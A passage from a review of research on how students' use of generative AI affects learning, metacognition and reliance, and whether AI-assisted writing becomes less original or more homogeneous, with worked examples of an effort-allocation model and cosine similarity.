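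Metacognition means thinking about one's own thinking, as when a writer plans, checks progress and judges the result. Fan and colleagues use "metacognitive laziness" to mean depending on AI for these activities and linking them less well to the task. Their evidence comes from records of clicks, keystrokes and page views during the revision hour. Students with ChatGPT tended to go back and forth between the chat and their essay. Those with the human expert more often returned from revising to the source texts, and those with no help more often connected their revisions to the texts and the instructions.

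The pattern fits the idea of metacognitive laziness, but the same records also contain evidence against it. Students with ChatGPT opened the instructions and scoring criteria more often than students with no help, and they planned and monitored their work about as often. Only the feedback tools, which led students through the criteria, increased how often they evaluated their own writing. A student who asks ChatGPT whether a paragraph meets the criteria may also be evaluating it, but the records cannot show this. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked a well-developed measure of metacognitive laziness, so it is better to treat it as a hypothesis about their students than as something they observed.

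*Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* suggests that leaving planning and checking to a model can also weaken motivation. Fan and colleagues saw no sign of this after one session, when students in all four groups gave similar answers about interest, effort, competence and pressure.

### Results from ordinary courses

An experiment that lasts a few hours may miss what happens over a term. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* (2025) reports on a cognition course for first-year computer science students at a Swedish technical university, where 118 of the 166 students took part in the study. Each student wrote a two- to three-page report using course concepts to evaluate a technical interface. The researchers, from Lund University, let students choose whether to write the report alone, draft it themselves and revise it with an LLM, or have an LLM draft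 it and then read and approve the result. Students could use any model, and the researchers did not record which.

The day after the deadline, the students sat a two-hour supervised exam on the same concepts. There was no notable difference in scores between students who had written alone, those who had revised with an LLM and those who had let it draft. In final grades, where 3 is a pass and 5 is the top grade, the students who revised with an LLM averaged 0.37 higher than those who wrote alone, and those who let it draft averaged 0.25 lower. The researchers write in the abstract that revising with an LLM "compared favourably", but either difference could be zero, and they call the evidence inconclusive. The grades also depended heavily on a take-home assignment, so they are a poor measure of what students can do alone.

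Classmates rated the reports without knowing how each was written. They scored the LLM-drafted reports about half a point higher out of five for writing quality, but correctly identified them only 34% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed among three options. A student who had an LLM write the report could therefore look like a better writer to classmates without knowing any more than they did in the exam.

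Students chose how to write the report, so the lack of a difference on the exam could hide a real effect. If stronger students tended to choose an LLM, their ability could have masked a loss. The researchers decided against random assignment partly because they thought it unethical to make students use methods they considered less effective. One short report is also a small part of a course, and the exam came so soon afterwards that most students had presumably studied for it in other ways.

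In *Characterizing Students' LLM Usage Behaviors and Their Association with Learning* (2026), Park, Orozco Vasquez and Conati followed 68 students through two offerings of a third-year research methods course. For homework, students read a research paper, summarised it critically and wrote discussion points. They could use an LLM if they reported which one and attached the prompts and output. In three midterm exams, they did the same kind of task in class without help, which makes the comparison between homework and exams unusually direct.

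The 23 students who reported using an LLM, mostly versions of ChatGPT, did worse at first. On the first midterm, students who had used one by then averaged 71.2, against 79.6 for the others, a statistically significant difference. The gaps on the second midterm (70.6 against 74.7) and the third (80.5 against 82.2) were not statistically significant.

The seven students who used an LLM for at least half of their homework scored 7–8% lower on each midterm than the 16 who used one less often. Those 16 scored about 3% lower than the students who reported no use. One of the seven relied on LLM summaries of the readings after the first midterm, and their scores fell from 65% to 48% to 38%. Another used LLMs for almost everything except writing whole answers, and their scores rose from 69% to 72% to 79%. Two students are too few to show what usually happens.

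Park and colleagues are encouraged by the narrowing gap and suggest that students learned to adjust their use after seeing their exam results. That is plausible because the exams closely matched the homework and would have exposed anyone who skipped the practice. But the gap between the first two midterms narrowed because the students without LLMs got worse, while the LLM users scored about the same. The paper also has no measure of students' ability before the course. Weaker students may have been more likely to use an LLM and then caught up, as they might have done anyway.

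The number of users may also be too low. Only a third of these students reported using an LLM, far fewer than in Stephenson and Armstrong's survey of British undergraduates. Park and colleagues think under-reporting was slight because students faced no penalty for disclosed use. But attaching every prompt is tedious, and a student who had an LLM write the whole assignment might not want to say so. If some heavy users were in the "no LLM" group, its average would be misleading.

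### What students think they can do alone

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Student Learning*, Manikonda, Si and colleagues (2026) surveyed 118 students in 12 AI-related courses at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in the United States. Most were confident that they could complete tasks without AI, and the average confidence rating was 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 4. Students who used several AI tools were less confident than those who used one.

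The survey separates two habits that a question about frequency of use would combine. Students who reported more "cognitive reliance", which includes using AI to organise ideas, evaluate work or solve problems, also reported more positive effects. "Early reliance" means turning to AI before thinking alone, searching for information or asking the instructor. Students who did this more reported both more academic benefits, such as better grades and easier time management, and more harms, such as lower motivation and weaker critical thinking. For example, a student who asks ChatGPT first may finish sooner and get better marks, but find problems harder to start alone.

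The link between early reliance and reported harm was strongest among students who said they checked AI output carefully. Checking may not protect students who skip the thinking, or careful students may be better at noticing harm that others miss. The survey cannot show which explanation is right, because it contains no test scores or other measure of learning.

Students can greatly misjudge how much AI affects their learning. At Middlebury, students who had worked without AI guessed that it would have raised their score on the later test by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the actual gain. Students who had been given access guessed 3.0 points, close to the actual 3.9. Experience seems to have made students more realistic, at least about a single assignment. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the benefits and harms reported in the Rensselaer survey as measured gains and losses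 in learning.

### Why the results differ

Time spent studying explains a good deal of what students can do once AI is removed. Middlebury students studied for about 33 minutes with or without AI, since there was little else to do in the lab, but students doing homework can stop as soon as they finish. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students without AI spent an average of 11.4 minutes on one task, compared with 5.9 minutes for students with AI. Those without AI then scored 53% on a quiz about the content, against 41% for those with it. Right after the session, 85% of the students without AI could accurately recall a line of the code, compared with 48% of the AI group.

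*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in mathematics since ChatGPT's release. When unsupervised, students finished word problems, which are easy to hand to AI, faster than before and appeared to do better on them. Under supervision, they were no faster and did worse. The researchers inferred AI use from the timing and the type of problem, so other changes over those years may have contributed.

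The most direct evidence on study time comes from Strömberg et al., who analysed 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary students. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which summarises their working paper, homework scores rose after students began using AI, but closed-book exam scores fell. Contractor and Reyes add that the losses were concentrated among students who finished their homework fastest. Students who used AI but took as long as non-users did just as well on the exams. Though students were not randomly assigned to AI, this suggests that much of the harm comes from cutting study short. Contractor and Reyes warn that the gains in their own study do not mean widespread AI use will raise learning overall, because students outside the lab may spend the saved time on something else.

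But time doesn't explain everything, because AI can also change how much students learn from each minute. A student who asks why a falling ball's mass doesn't matter may understand the answer sooner than one who searches for it, but a student who asks for the finished solution doesn't have to recall or work out anything. Psychologists call the effort of recalling and working things out a "desirable difficulty", which Barcaui, in *ChatGPT as cognitive crutch*, describes as a challenge that makes studying less fluent in the short term but improves memory later. In an experiment by Shen and Tamkin, programmers who learned an unfamiliar code library with AI did worse on a later unaided test than those who learned it without. Among the AI users, those who asked the assistant to explain its code did better than those who had it do the work.

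The purpose of the task also matters. At Middlebury, researchers told students that their main job was to learn the topic and that tests would follow. Each correct answer earned a ticket in a cash lottery, so students who had ChatGPT write the essay and ignored the topic would have earned fewer tickets. In Park and colleagues' course, instructors graded the homework only for completion, so a student could get full credit for pasting in an answer and lose marks only at the next midterm.

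The results also depend on what the researchers measured. Students who write their own code have an advantage when asked to recall a line of it, as the generation effect would predict. A multiple-choice test on carbon capture gives no such advantage to students who wrote their own essay, because a clear explanation from ChatGPT may be just as useful. Neither test shows whether students can write a better essay on their own, which is what a writing course is meant to teach. The unaided essays at Middlebury come closest, but students who knew more facts about the topic would write better essays on it even if their writing had not improved. A test of writing skill would need a topic that neither group had studied with AI.

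Fan and colleagues tested GPT-4, and Contractor and Reyes tested GPT-4o. Far stronger models are now available. A newer model can give better explanations, but it can also write a complete essay with less input from the student, so it is hard to tell whether the average gain would now be larger or smaller.

Most of the follow-ups were short. Fan and colleagues tested students within a day, and Contractor and Reyes after a week. The programming students took their second quiz after 48 hours, and the gap had not widened, so the AI group had learned less in the first place rather than forgotten faster. None of these experiments can show the effect of using AI for most assignments over several years. Strömberg et al. followed students for longer and estimate that those who used AI also did worse on entrance exams.

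## Why do students come to lean on the model?

Most students know that AI can harm their learning, so ignorance of the risk does little to explain why they rely on it. Contractor and Reyes asked the Middlebury students how generative AI affects learning in college. Of those who named any effect, 69% named both a way it helps and a way it hurts. *Trained to stop learning* (2026), a report from the British higher-education news site Wonkhe, surveyed 1,055 students at 52 UK institutions and found that 59% worried AI could reduce their critical thinking.

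### Saving mental effort

Cognitive offloading means using an outside aid, such as a shopping list, to reduce the mental work of a task. It is usually sensible. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *From cognitive outsourcing to reallocation*, borrow a distinction from Lodge and Loble between beneficial offloading, in which AI takes over incidental work, and detrimental offloading, in which it takes over the thinking that builds understanding. A student loses nothing by having a model put four answer options into the platform's format, but skips that thinking by having it come up with the misconceptions behind them.

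Yan and colleagues interviewed 38 undergraduates, half in Japan and half in China, about essays they wrote outside class. During the interviews, the students opened their chat histories and explained each step, then handed over logs containing 125 exchanges. Sixteen had used AI to offload work, and eight of those had it write whole pieces. Thirty-one used it as an assistant for ideas, background and corrections, and eight treated it as a partner for discussing readings or exploring ideas. Some students used it in more than one of these ways.

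Many of the students who used AI as an assistant wanted to learn. Yet 29 of the 38 mostly asked one question, took the answer and stopped. Some pasted in the title of the assignment and, if they disliked the reply, sent the same prompt again without explaining what was wrong. Yan and colleagues call this the "efficiency paradox", in which the work goes faster but the student thinks less. One student, who used to search through library books and decide which passages were worth citing, said that with ChatGPT, "I didn't do the selecting and discarding myself".

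Yan and colleagues blame habit and a lack of guidance more than bad intentions. Most students thought of AI as a better search engine or a translator, and several had never considered discussing a paper with it. Their teachers banned copying but gave little concrete advice on good use, so students did what was easiest.

This account is plausible, but the researchers recruited students through personal contacts and did not test what they had learned. The logs contain only about three exchanges per student. A student who asks a single question is also not necessarily passive, since they may close the chat and think hard about the answer.

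### Text that feels understood

Students who read a finished argument may miss gaps they would have found by working it out themselves, because people tend to mistake ease of reading for understanding. *When Are AI Shortcuts Bad for Student Writing*, an article from the American educators' association ASCD, describes an experiment by Stadler et al. (2024). University students in Germany researched and wrote about the risks of nanoparticles in sunscreen, using either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. Those with ChatGPT found the task much easier but wrote less accurate and less nuanced answers.

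In Wonkhe's survey, 38% of students said they sometimes submit work that they could not fully explain without going back to their sources. In the focus groups, students usually remembered their main argument but were less clear about how the evidence supported it. One doctoral student realised that she "had depended on GPT to know for [her]" only when she had to present her research and could not remember it.

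This gap existed before AI, however. Another student recalled classmates who, years earlier, wrote well about theories they could not explain. Wonkhe also found that features of the assessment predicted the problem more strongly than AI use did. The Middlebury students with ChatGPT learned more without feeling that they had, so its fluent explanations did not make them overconfident.

### Low confidence

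Even before LLMs, few students wrote questions when the task was optional. Low confidence and lack of time are likely reasons, but the participation figures do not show why.

Students who use AI now provide more direct evidence. One student in the Japan–China study had AI write part of an essay, explaining, "I feel like I can't write that way myself." A psychology student told Wonkhe that her course assumed she knew statistics that nobody had taught her, so she asked ChatGPT to explain the output of her statistics software.

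Low confidence does not seem to determine how much students use AI, though. Wonkhe sorted its respondents into four groups based on similar answers. Two groups used AI at the same rate, but 71% of one were very confident that they understood the work they submitted, compared with 15% of the other. A third group used AI most for drafting, and it stood out for its low opinion of the course's assessments. At Middlebury, the students who had ChatGPT write for them had scored higher on the opening test than those who used it as a tutor. That was only about six people, but the result does not fit the idea that weak students are the ones who delegate.

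AI can also help an anxious student get started. A student with dyslexia entered the learning outcomes for a 6,000-word dissertation into Microsoft's Copilot, asked for a framework and then wrote within it. She said she understood and remembered her work better than she did without AI, although nobody tested this.

### The choice to delegate

Sometimes handing over the work is a reasonable choice given what the student gains from it. Contractor and Reyes describe this choice with an economic model. The student divides effort between research, which means reading and searching, and writing, which includes taking notes. Both build knowledge. Writing also produces the essay, and the more the student knows, the better the essay is. In a simplified version, with r for research effort and w for writing effort:

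- Knowledge: K = r + w
- Essay quality: Q = w + K
- Payoff: (value of knowledge × K) + (value of essay quality × Q) − (r² + w²)/2

The last part is the burden of effort. Because of the squared terms, each extra unit of effort is harder than the one before, as it is for anyone getting tired.

If AI writes the essay, its quality no longer depends on how hard the student works, so the student has less reason to read and take notes.

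Suppose, with invented numbers, that knowledge and essay quality are each worth 1 point per unit to the student, and that AI can write an essay of quality 6. If the student writes the essay, a unit of research brings 2 points, one for the knowledge and one for the improvement it makes to the essay. A unit of writing brings 3, because it builds knowledge in the same way and also improves the essay directly. The student does best to add effort until the burden of a little more would equal its benefit, which in this example happens at 2 units of research and 3 of writing. If AI writes the essay, a unit of either activity brings only 1 point, so the student stops at 1 unit of each.

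Now suppose there will be a supervised exam on the same topic, which makes knowledge worth 2 points per unit. The best choices become:

| Situation | Research | Writing | Knowledge | Essay quality | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exam, student writes | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 6.5 |
| No exam, AI writes | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Exam, student writes | 3 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 12.5 |
| Exam, AI writes | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

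Without the exam, the student is better off delegating the essay to the AI, which yields 7 points compared with 6.5 for writing it. The AI's essay is worse than the student's would have been, but the effort saved makes up for that. The student ends up with 2 units of knowledge instead of 5. With the exam, the student is better off writing the essay and learns 7 units.

Whether the exam persuades a student to write the essay depends on how good the AI is. If the AI could write an essay of quality 9, delegating would give the student 13 points even with the exam, compared with 12.5 for writing. An exam that was enough to change a student's mind when models were weaker may not be enough now, unless it counts for more. It would still help, because a student who delegates learns 4 units with the exam ahead but only 2 without it.

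AI can also improve the student's own work. Suppose there is no exam, the AI's essay again has quality 6, and the student can ask the AI for explanations, so each unit of research produces 1.5 units of knowledge. Writing the essay now yields 9 points and delegating it about 7.6, so the student writes it and learns 7.5 units of knowledge, compared with 5 without AI.

Contractor and Reyes built their model to explain their experimental results, so its agreement with those results does not test it. The model also treats delegation as all or nothing and assumes that students know what they will gain or lose. The students in Japan and China who drifted into asking for quick answers do not seem to have weighed gains against losses.

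### Marks for the finished product

The problem in the example is that knowledge earns nothing beyond what shows in the essay, not that the essay earns marks. If essay quality were worth twice as much, the student would delegate only to an AI that could write an essay of at least quality 8, up from 5.5. But this assumes that a student can always write a better essay by working harder. Real marks have a ceiling, and the essays that ChatGPT wrote at Middlebury were far better than the average student's own, so making the essay worth more could also push students towards delegating.

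Students' accounts suggest many courses mainly reward the finished work. Only 21% of Wonkhe's respondents felt their course mainly rewards thinking and reasoning, and 33% agreed they could get good grades without deep understanding. Students who thought their course mainly rewards outputs used AI at about twice the rate of those who felt it valued their thinking. One student gave a model the assignment brief and marking criteria, had it work out a structure that would meet them, and then filled it in.

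An exam can change how much students lean on AI. A maths student with an exam in a few months said that she had to do her assignments herself instead of "just allowing AI to carry it for me". At the same university, a computing student whose module had only coursework used AI to structure a whole assignment on "autopilot" and did badly. A biomedical science student said that before an exam she argued with the AI and had it quiz her until she could manage alone, but for coursework she just wanted to finish.

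*Trained to stop learning* (Dickinson and Marshall, 2026), an article announcing the report of the same name, concludes that assessment design, not AI policy, determines whether students use AI to learn or to produce work. "Determines" is too strong for this evidence. The survey found correlations, and the cause could run the other way, since a student who gets good marks for AI-written work may decide that the course rewards outputs. The maths and computing students differed in subject as well as assessment. The focus groups consisted of student representatives, who are probably more engaged than most students, and all the evidence is self-reported.

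The evidence on policy is even thinner. Students described rules that were vague or contradictory. One student asked her department what was allowed and was told to ask the academic integrity lead, who turned out to run the module and gave her the same advice. This shows that unclear rules guide students poorly, but not what effect clear rules would have. The claim about assessment is still plausible because it fits the model and the Middlebury experiment, in which knowledge helped and few students had ChatGPT do all the writing.

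### Deadlines and dull modules

A student who is short of time gains more by delegating. In Contractor and Reyes's full model, the time saved has its own value. If a student in the example has a shift at work and values the time saved at 3 points, delegating to the AI with the quality-6 essay is worth 13 points even with the exam, and the student stops writing.

Wonkhe's *Appendix* (2026), a further analysis of the same survey, supports this in part. Among students who used AI, 40% of those eligible for means-tested bursaries said time pressure and deadlines were a major factor in how they used it, compared with 17% of the others. But eligible students were 9 percentage points less likely to use AI for assessed work. Pressure may therefore affect what students use AI for more than whether they use it.

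Time pressure does not always lead to overreliance. A humanities student who had to write an essay for a module with no teaching used AI to find sources, but she checked that each one existed and built her own argument. Wonkhe acknowledges that some students who said they lacked time had chosen to skip lectures, though it believes more were juggling real demands.

Boredom has a similar effect. Of the students who found their course "not very often" stimulating, 74% used AI for assessed work, compared with 57% of those who found it "very often" stimulating. The less stimulated students were also more likely to use it for drafting and writing (13.8% against 6.0%). A business student taking compulsory statistics let AI do the working and then "formatted it to look like mine". In the example without an exam, a student who sees no value in knowing the topic would delegate to any AI that could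 write an essay of quality 2.5, and would learn nothing.

### When AI does not reduce effort

Some students work as hard with AI as without it but put the effort into different parts of the task. Yan and colleagues call this "cognitive reallocation". One student in their study said he used to spend much of his effort on searching and now spent it on checking the quality and balance of his report. He had the AI suggest topics, a plan and draft sections, questioned it about the theory, and asked for keywords to use in his own search for literature. Another noticed that instant answers "fade quickly", so he wrote short notes after each session. This pattern was uncommon, as only eight of the 38 students moved back and forth between AI and their own work throughout an assignment.

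In HEPI's *Student Generative Artificial Intelligence Survey 2026* (2026), one student described using AI for summaries and outlines to make time for critical analysis, while another wrote, "I'm not using my brain at all." Measurements of Middlebury students in a lab showed a shift from writing to reading and searching, which gives the first student's account some support, though the Middlebury students had little else to do there.

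A 2026 study at Iowa State University suggests that writing with AI can take more careful thought. According to The Jerusalem Post, Abram Anders and Emily Dux Speltz followed 38 undergraduates from 22 majors who took an experimental course on AI and writing in autumn 2023 or autumn 2024. The researchers analysed what the students wrote about their experience after completing exercises and their own projects. Iowa State University (2023) describes one class in which students asked a chatbot for a song about college, then compared the result with what they got from more specific prompts, such as one asking for punk rock. They then wrote prompts that combined instructions with examples and reasoning. To do this well, a student has to decide what the text should be like and judge whether the output matches.

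The study shows how much thinking students felt they did, not how much they learned. Anders taught the class he studied, and its subject was how to use AI well, so his students had more reason to compare several versions than a student with a history essay due in the morning. The chatbots of 2023 needed more careful instructions than current ones do, so students today may get good results with less of the thinking the course required.

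## Does content written with a model become less original?

The 2023 warning about "content lacking originality" could mean that a student copied the work, that it resembles what classmates wrote, or that the ideas and judgements in it are not the student's own.

A text can pass one of these tests and fail another. Ana, the biology student who pasted her teacher's instructions into a model, did not copy from anyone, because the model composed a new question. But if thirty classmates do the same, they may all hand in nearly the same question about red blood cells, and none of them will have done the thinking. A student who invents the falling-ball question has done all the thinking, though half the class may have had the same idea. A student who translates an obscure foreign article has copied all of it, even though the result is unlike anyone else's work.

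Copying is the easiest of the three to check, but the check reveals little about language models. Contractor and Reyes ran the Middlebury essays through software that searches the open web for matching sentences. It flagged almost nothing in either group, although an AI-text detector classified far more of the AI group's writing as AI-written. Checking whether students' work has become more alike requires a different method.

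### How researchers measure similarity

Researchers usually compare texts using an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar content and style get similar lists. Researchers treat each list as the coordinates of an arrow and calculate the cosine of the angle between two arrows, called cosine similarity. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

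To calculate cosine similarity, we multiply the two lists together number by number, add up the products, and divide by the product of the two arrows' lengths. Real lists contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose a question about a falling ball becomes (3, 4), one about a falling stone becomes (4, 3) and one about osmosis becomes (4, −3). Each arrow has a length of 5.

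- Ball and stone: (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96
- Ball and osmosis: (3 × 4 − 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0

In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) measure how alike a group's texts are by comparing each text with every other text and averaging the similarity scores. If the average rises, the texts have become more alike, which researchers call homogenisation.

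The average similarity score is hard to interpret without a comparison. Contractor and Reyes found a similarity of 0.79 between essays on the same prompt, 0.72 between essays on the same topic with different prompts, and 0.16 between essays on different topics. Changing the prompt within a topic lowered the score by only 0.07, so even small gaps between groups can matter. Scores from different embedding models are not comparable, and a single score mixes a text's content with its style. Jo and Raghavan guard against these problems by using seven embedding models and four measures based on shared wording or repetition.

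### A question bank full of near-duplicates

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 physics students each write a question on falling bodies, and that the exam can ask ten kinds of question on the topic, such as how fast a ball lands, how long it takes to fall, how high it goes when thrown upwards, or what a graph of its motion shows. An even bank of these questions has ten of each kind. In a repetitive bank, most students asked a model for "a question on falling bodies", and 64 of the questions ask for the speed on landing, with an apple or a stone in place of the ball. The other nine kinds have four questions each.

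| | Even bank | Repetitive bank |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of question a student meets in ten random questions, on average | 6.7 | 4.1 |
| Questions a student has to answer, on average, to meet one of a particular rarer kind | 9 | 20 |
| Practice score of a student who can only work out landing speed and guesses the rest | 33% | 73% |
| That student's score on an exam with one question of each kind | 33% | 33% |

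This assumes that each guess is among four answer options. A student using the repetitive bank sees fewer kinds of question and, worse, gets a practice score that hides the gap. A student who scores 73% in practice has little reason to study further. A few versions of the same problem help build speed, but 64 are too many.

Each of the 64 questions may be correct, clear and at the right level, so a classmate who reviews them one at a time has no reason to reject any. RiPPLE's recommendations by topic would not help if all 100 questions were tagged "falling bodies".

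### Model drafts and what people make of them

*Can We Trust AI-Generated Educational Content?* compared material that students and a model made for the same learnersourcing task. In 2022, students in a first-year programming course at the University of Auckland wrote short pieces of code with explanations for their classmates. The teaching team gave them six examples to start from. The researchers gave OpenAI's Codex either three or all six of those examples, had it produce 100 more, and added these to the students' pool on RiPPLE.

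Students then reviewed the whole pool without knowing the source of each item, and rated the Codex items and the students' items as equally correct and helpful. But the Codex items stayed close to the teachers' examples, while the students' items varied more in length and in the programming language features they used.

The set-up encouraged more variety from the students than from Codex. The students' instructions let them write anything from a few lines to an entire program, whereas the prompt for Codex was a list of examples ending with a cue for the next one, and a model built to continue text tends to continue the pattern. No student in the study worked with Codex, so the result shows only what a bank might have looked like in 2022 if students had pasted in a model's output unchanged.

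People usually change the output at least a little, which restores some variety. Jo and Raghavan randomly assigned online adults to write alone or with GPT-5 mini. In one experiment 200 people wrote a short story, and in the other 400 wrote a sales pitch for a digital camera. Most of those with AI asked it for at least one complete draft, and many of the drafted stories began with the narrator waking up. The first drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another than the texts people submitted, as measured by embedding models. Even so, in 19 of 28 statistical tests, the texts submitted by people with AI were significantly more alike than those by people who wrote alone.

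The experiments also varied how participants earned a bonus. Half competed to be the most original, and the other half had to meet a quality standard, which for story writers meant imagining they were aiming for an A in an introductory writing class. Among people using AI, rewarding originality made the pitches more varied on six of the seven embedding models. The results for stories were mostly in the same direction, but the differences were too small to rule out chance. Originality came with modestly lower technical quality. Most coursework resembles the quality-standard condition, so marking to a rubric may encourage students who use AI to keep its standard phrasing and structure.

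Story writers who kept little of the AI's text produced stories about as varied as those written without AI, while those who kept a lot produced more similar ones. However, the participants decided how much to keep, and someone with an unusual idea may have had less use for the AI's version.

Having a model revise a finished essay can also reduce variety, depending on the instructions. Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, had GPT-5 mini rework 1,375 student essays about car-free cities or the American electoral college. One prompt asked the model to improve the essay, another to strengthen its argument and add rebuttals, and a third to rewrite it in its own way. GPT-5 then scored every version from 1 to 5 on several features.

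Scores for cohesion, or how well the parts of an essay connect, became much more uniform. When simply asked to improve the essay, the model raised the weakest third from 2.09 to 4.07 and the strongest third from 3.49 to 4.12. The variance, or spread, of cohesion scores fell by 68–78% across the three prompts. The variance in depth of argument fell by about half with the "improve" and "rewrite" prompts but nearly doubled with the prompt that asked for stronger arguments.

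The cohesion result is less worrying than it sounds, because two essays can both score 4 for cohesion and argue opposite things, and few teachers would regret losing disjointed essays. The researchers also ran the prompts themselves, so no student decided which changes to accept, and one GPT-5 model evaluated another's output.

Even brief comments from a model may narrow people's ideas slightly. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, asked 247 online adults to write two short essays each. Some worked alone, and some had an assistant, either GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6, that gave feedback of at most 50 words at a time. To compare ideas separately from wording, the researchers had another model list three to five key points from each essay, then measured how similar these were. Average similarity was 0.735 for people writing alone and 0.748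 for those with an assistant. If the assistant made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 3 times in 100. The essays written with an assistant were also better.

A third group had both models, each with a different role, such as raising counterarguments or checking evidence. Their ideas were about as varied (0.737) as those of people writing alone, though the difference from the single-assistant group could be due to chance. If the benefit is real, it probably comes from the roles. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave standard creativity tests to people and to many models, and found that different models' answers were much more alike than different people's. So students who use different chatbots may still get similar ideas.

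### Changes in real coursework and admissions essays

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, and adults recruited online have different motives from students. Collections of real student work cover longer periods but rarely record who used a model.

Colando, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models*, studied 1,619 reports from an introductory statistics course at Carnegie Mellon University between 2021 and 2025. Students chose from the same four datasets throughout. Using features such as word length and the use of "I" and "we", the researchers trained a statistical classifier to distinguish earlier student reports, published articles by statisticians and model-generated text, then applied it to the later reports.

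Student reports from 2024 and 2025 had moved towards the style of both the models and the experts, though very few looked entirely machine-written. The verb "underscore" never appeared in the 691 reports from 2021 and 2022, but students used it 35 times in the 758 later ones. "Enhance" went from 14 uses to 122. The change was greatest in the introductions and discussions, where students explain why a question matters and what the results mean. Colando and colleagues had expected students to consult models most for sections they felt unsure about or did not connect with the course material.

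This is good evidence that models influenced the writing, but the study did not measure whether the reports became more alike. A change in style also does not mean a change in ideas. *How Large Language Models Are Changing MOOC Essay Answers* (Leppänen, Aunimo and colleagues, 2025) found that answers in a free online course on AI ethics changed in length and style after ChatGPT's release, while their general themes did not necessarily change.

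*LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends* combined an experiment with an analysis of more than 160,000 essays for admission to American universities. Essays written after ChatGPT's release used more varied words to express more similar ideas. For example, one applicant may write of resilience, another of tenacity and a third of inner strength, but all three describe losing a match and coming back. In the experiment, according to an opinion piece in the Greek newspaper To Vima, students used AI either to revise an old admissions essay or to generate a new one. Both methods made ideas more alike, but the revised essays stayed more distinct than the generated ones.

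Lee, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Divide in Generative AI*, examined 81,663 applications to one selective university and found that surface features of the essays, including vocabulary, converged. Vocabulary can converge even when each essay uses a wider range of words, because all the essays can end up with a similar range. The writing changed most among rejected applicants and those who received application fee waivers for financial need.

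Before-and-after comparisons can mislead, because writing also changes for other reasons. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) measured the share of four-word phrases that appear in more than one paper at CHI, a conference on how people use computers. The share averaged 0.39% from 2009 to 2020 and rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% from 2021 to 2025. But the rise began before ChatGPT existed, and the share fell back to 0.39% in 2026, when researchers probably used models most. The study of 160,000 admissions essays did check for earlier trends and pandemic effects, and neither explained the change.

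### Why the Middlebury essays did not converge

At Middlebury, access to ChatGPT did not make essays more alike. Contractor and Reyes found that the average similarity among essays on the same prompt was 0.788 in the group without AI and only 0.003 higher in the group with access. This increase is less than a twentieth of the difference in similarity between essays on the same prompt and essays on different prompts. When students wrote without help a week later, the essays from the group with access were still no more alike.

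Contractor and Reyes suggest that their prompts were open-ended, with many valid answers, whereas brainstorming tasks lead people towards the same AI suggestions. This is hard to reconcile with the results for fiction, which is even more open-ended. In Doshi and Hauser (2024), *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, some people received story ideas from a model before writing eight-sentence stories. Their stories were more creative individually but more similar to one another.

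The Middlebury prompts may have been too narrow for ChatGPT to reduce variety much further. For one, students had to analyse three named barriers to carbon capture, and everyone writing on a topic had the same introductory article. But the openness of the task cannot be the whole explanation, because the camera pitch was also narrow, with everyone given the same product details, and AI did make those texts more alike.

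The amount of AI text in the finished work probably matters more. Most of the Middlebury students with access either did not use ChatGPT or used it as a tutor and wrote most of the essay themselves. In the camera experiment, the typical participant kept most of the AI's phrasing, even when the bonus was for originality. The Middlebury result therefore shows only that a class in which most students write for themselves can use ChatGPT without the essays becoming noticeably more alike. It does not show that an essay written by ChatGPT is as distinctive as a student's own.

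Contractor and Reyes may also have missed a small effect because they compared whole essays on the same subject, which were bound to look similar. If students with ChatGPT had chosen slightly more similar examples, the overall score might barely have changed. Kumar and colleagues compared ideas one by one and found a small change, although their participants had much less help.

The type of model can also change the result. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023) had people write essays alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. Essays written with InstructGPT were more alike than those written alone, but essays written with plain GPT-3 were not, although the two models contributed about equally. Today's chatbots have had similar training, so the InstructGPT result is more relevant to them.

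A single essay also can't show the effects of regular use. *When ChatGPT is gone: Creativity reverts, and homogeneity persists* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, Peking University, 2024) tracked 61 college students through seven days of creative tasks and followed up after 30 days. If the finding in its title is right, students who get used to a model's ideas may keep producing similar ones without it, but a study of 61 students doing creative exercises is weak evidence about coursework.

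### Do students feel the work is theirs?

A finished text does not show whose thinking went into it, so some researchers ask writers whether they see themselves as its author. The answers are informative, but feeling like the author is different from having done the work. Draxler et al. (2024) describe an "AI ghostwriter effect", in which people do not feel they own AI-generated text but still declare themselves its authors.

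Christenson, de Langis and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*, tested whether limiting access to a model changes this. They randomly divided 24 students at the University of Minnesota into three groups of eight. Each student had about half an hour to write at least 300 words on whether colleges should encourage students to follow their interests instead of their job prospects. One group had no AI, another had unlimited use of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the third could send it only three prompts, receiving up to 100 words of general guidance each time.

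Two writing consultants gave the three groups almost the same average marks, between 88% and 89%. But 62.5% of the students with limited access said they would submit the essay as their own work, compared with 25% of those with unlimited access. The unlimited group also reported less creative expression and used more of its prompts for small corrections, whereas the limited group asked for more major revisions.

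With eight students in each group, those percentages are five people and two people. Even if the limits made no difference, a gap of at least three people would occur by chance about 3 times in 10. The other six students with unlimited access were all unsure whether they would submit the essay, perhaps because they did not know whether a teacher would allow it, so their doubts may be about rules as much as authorship.

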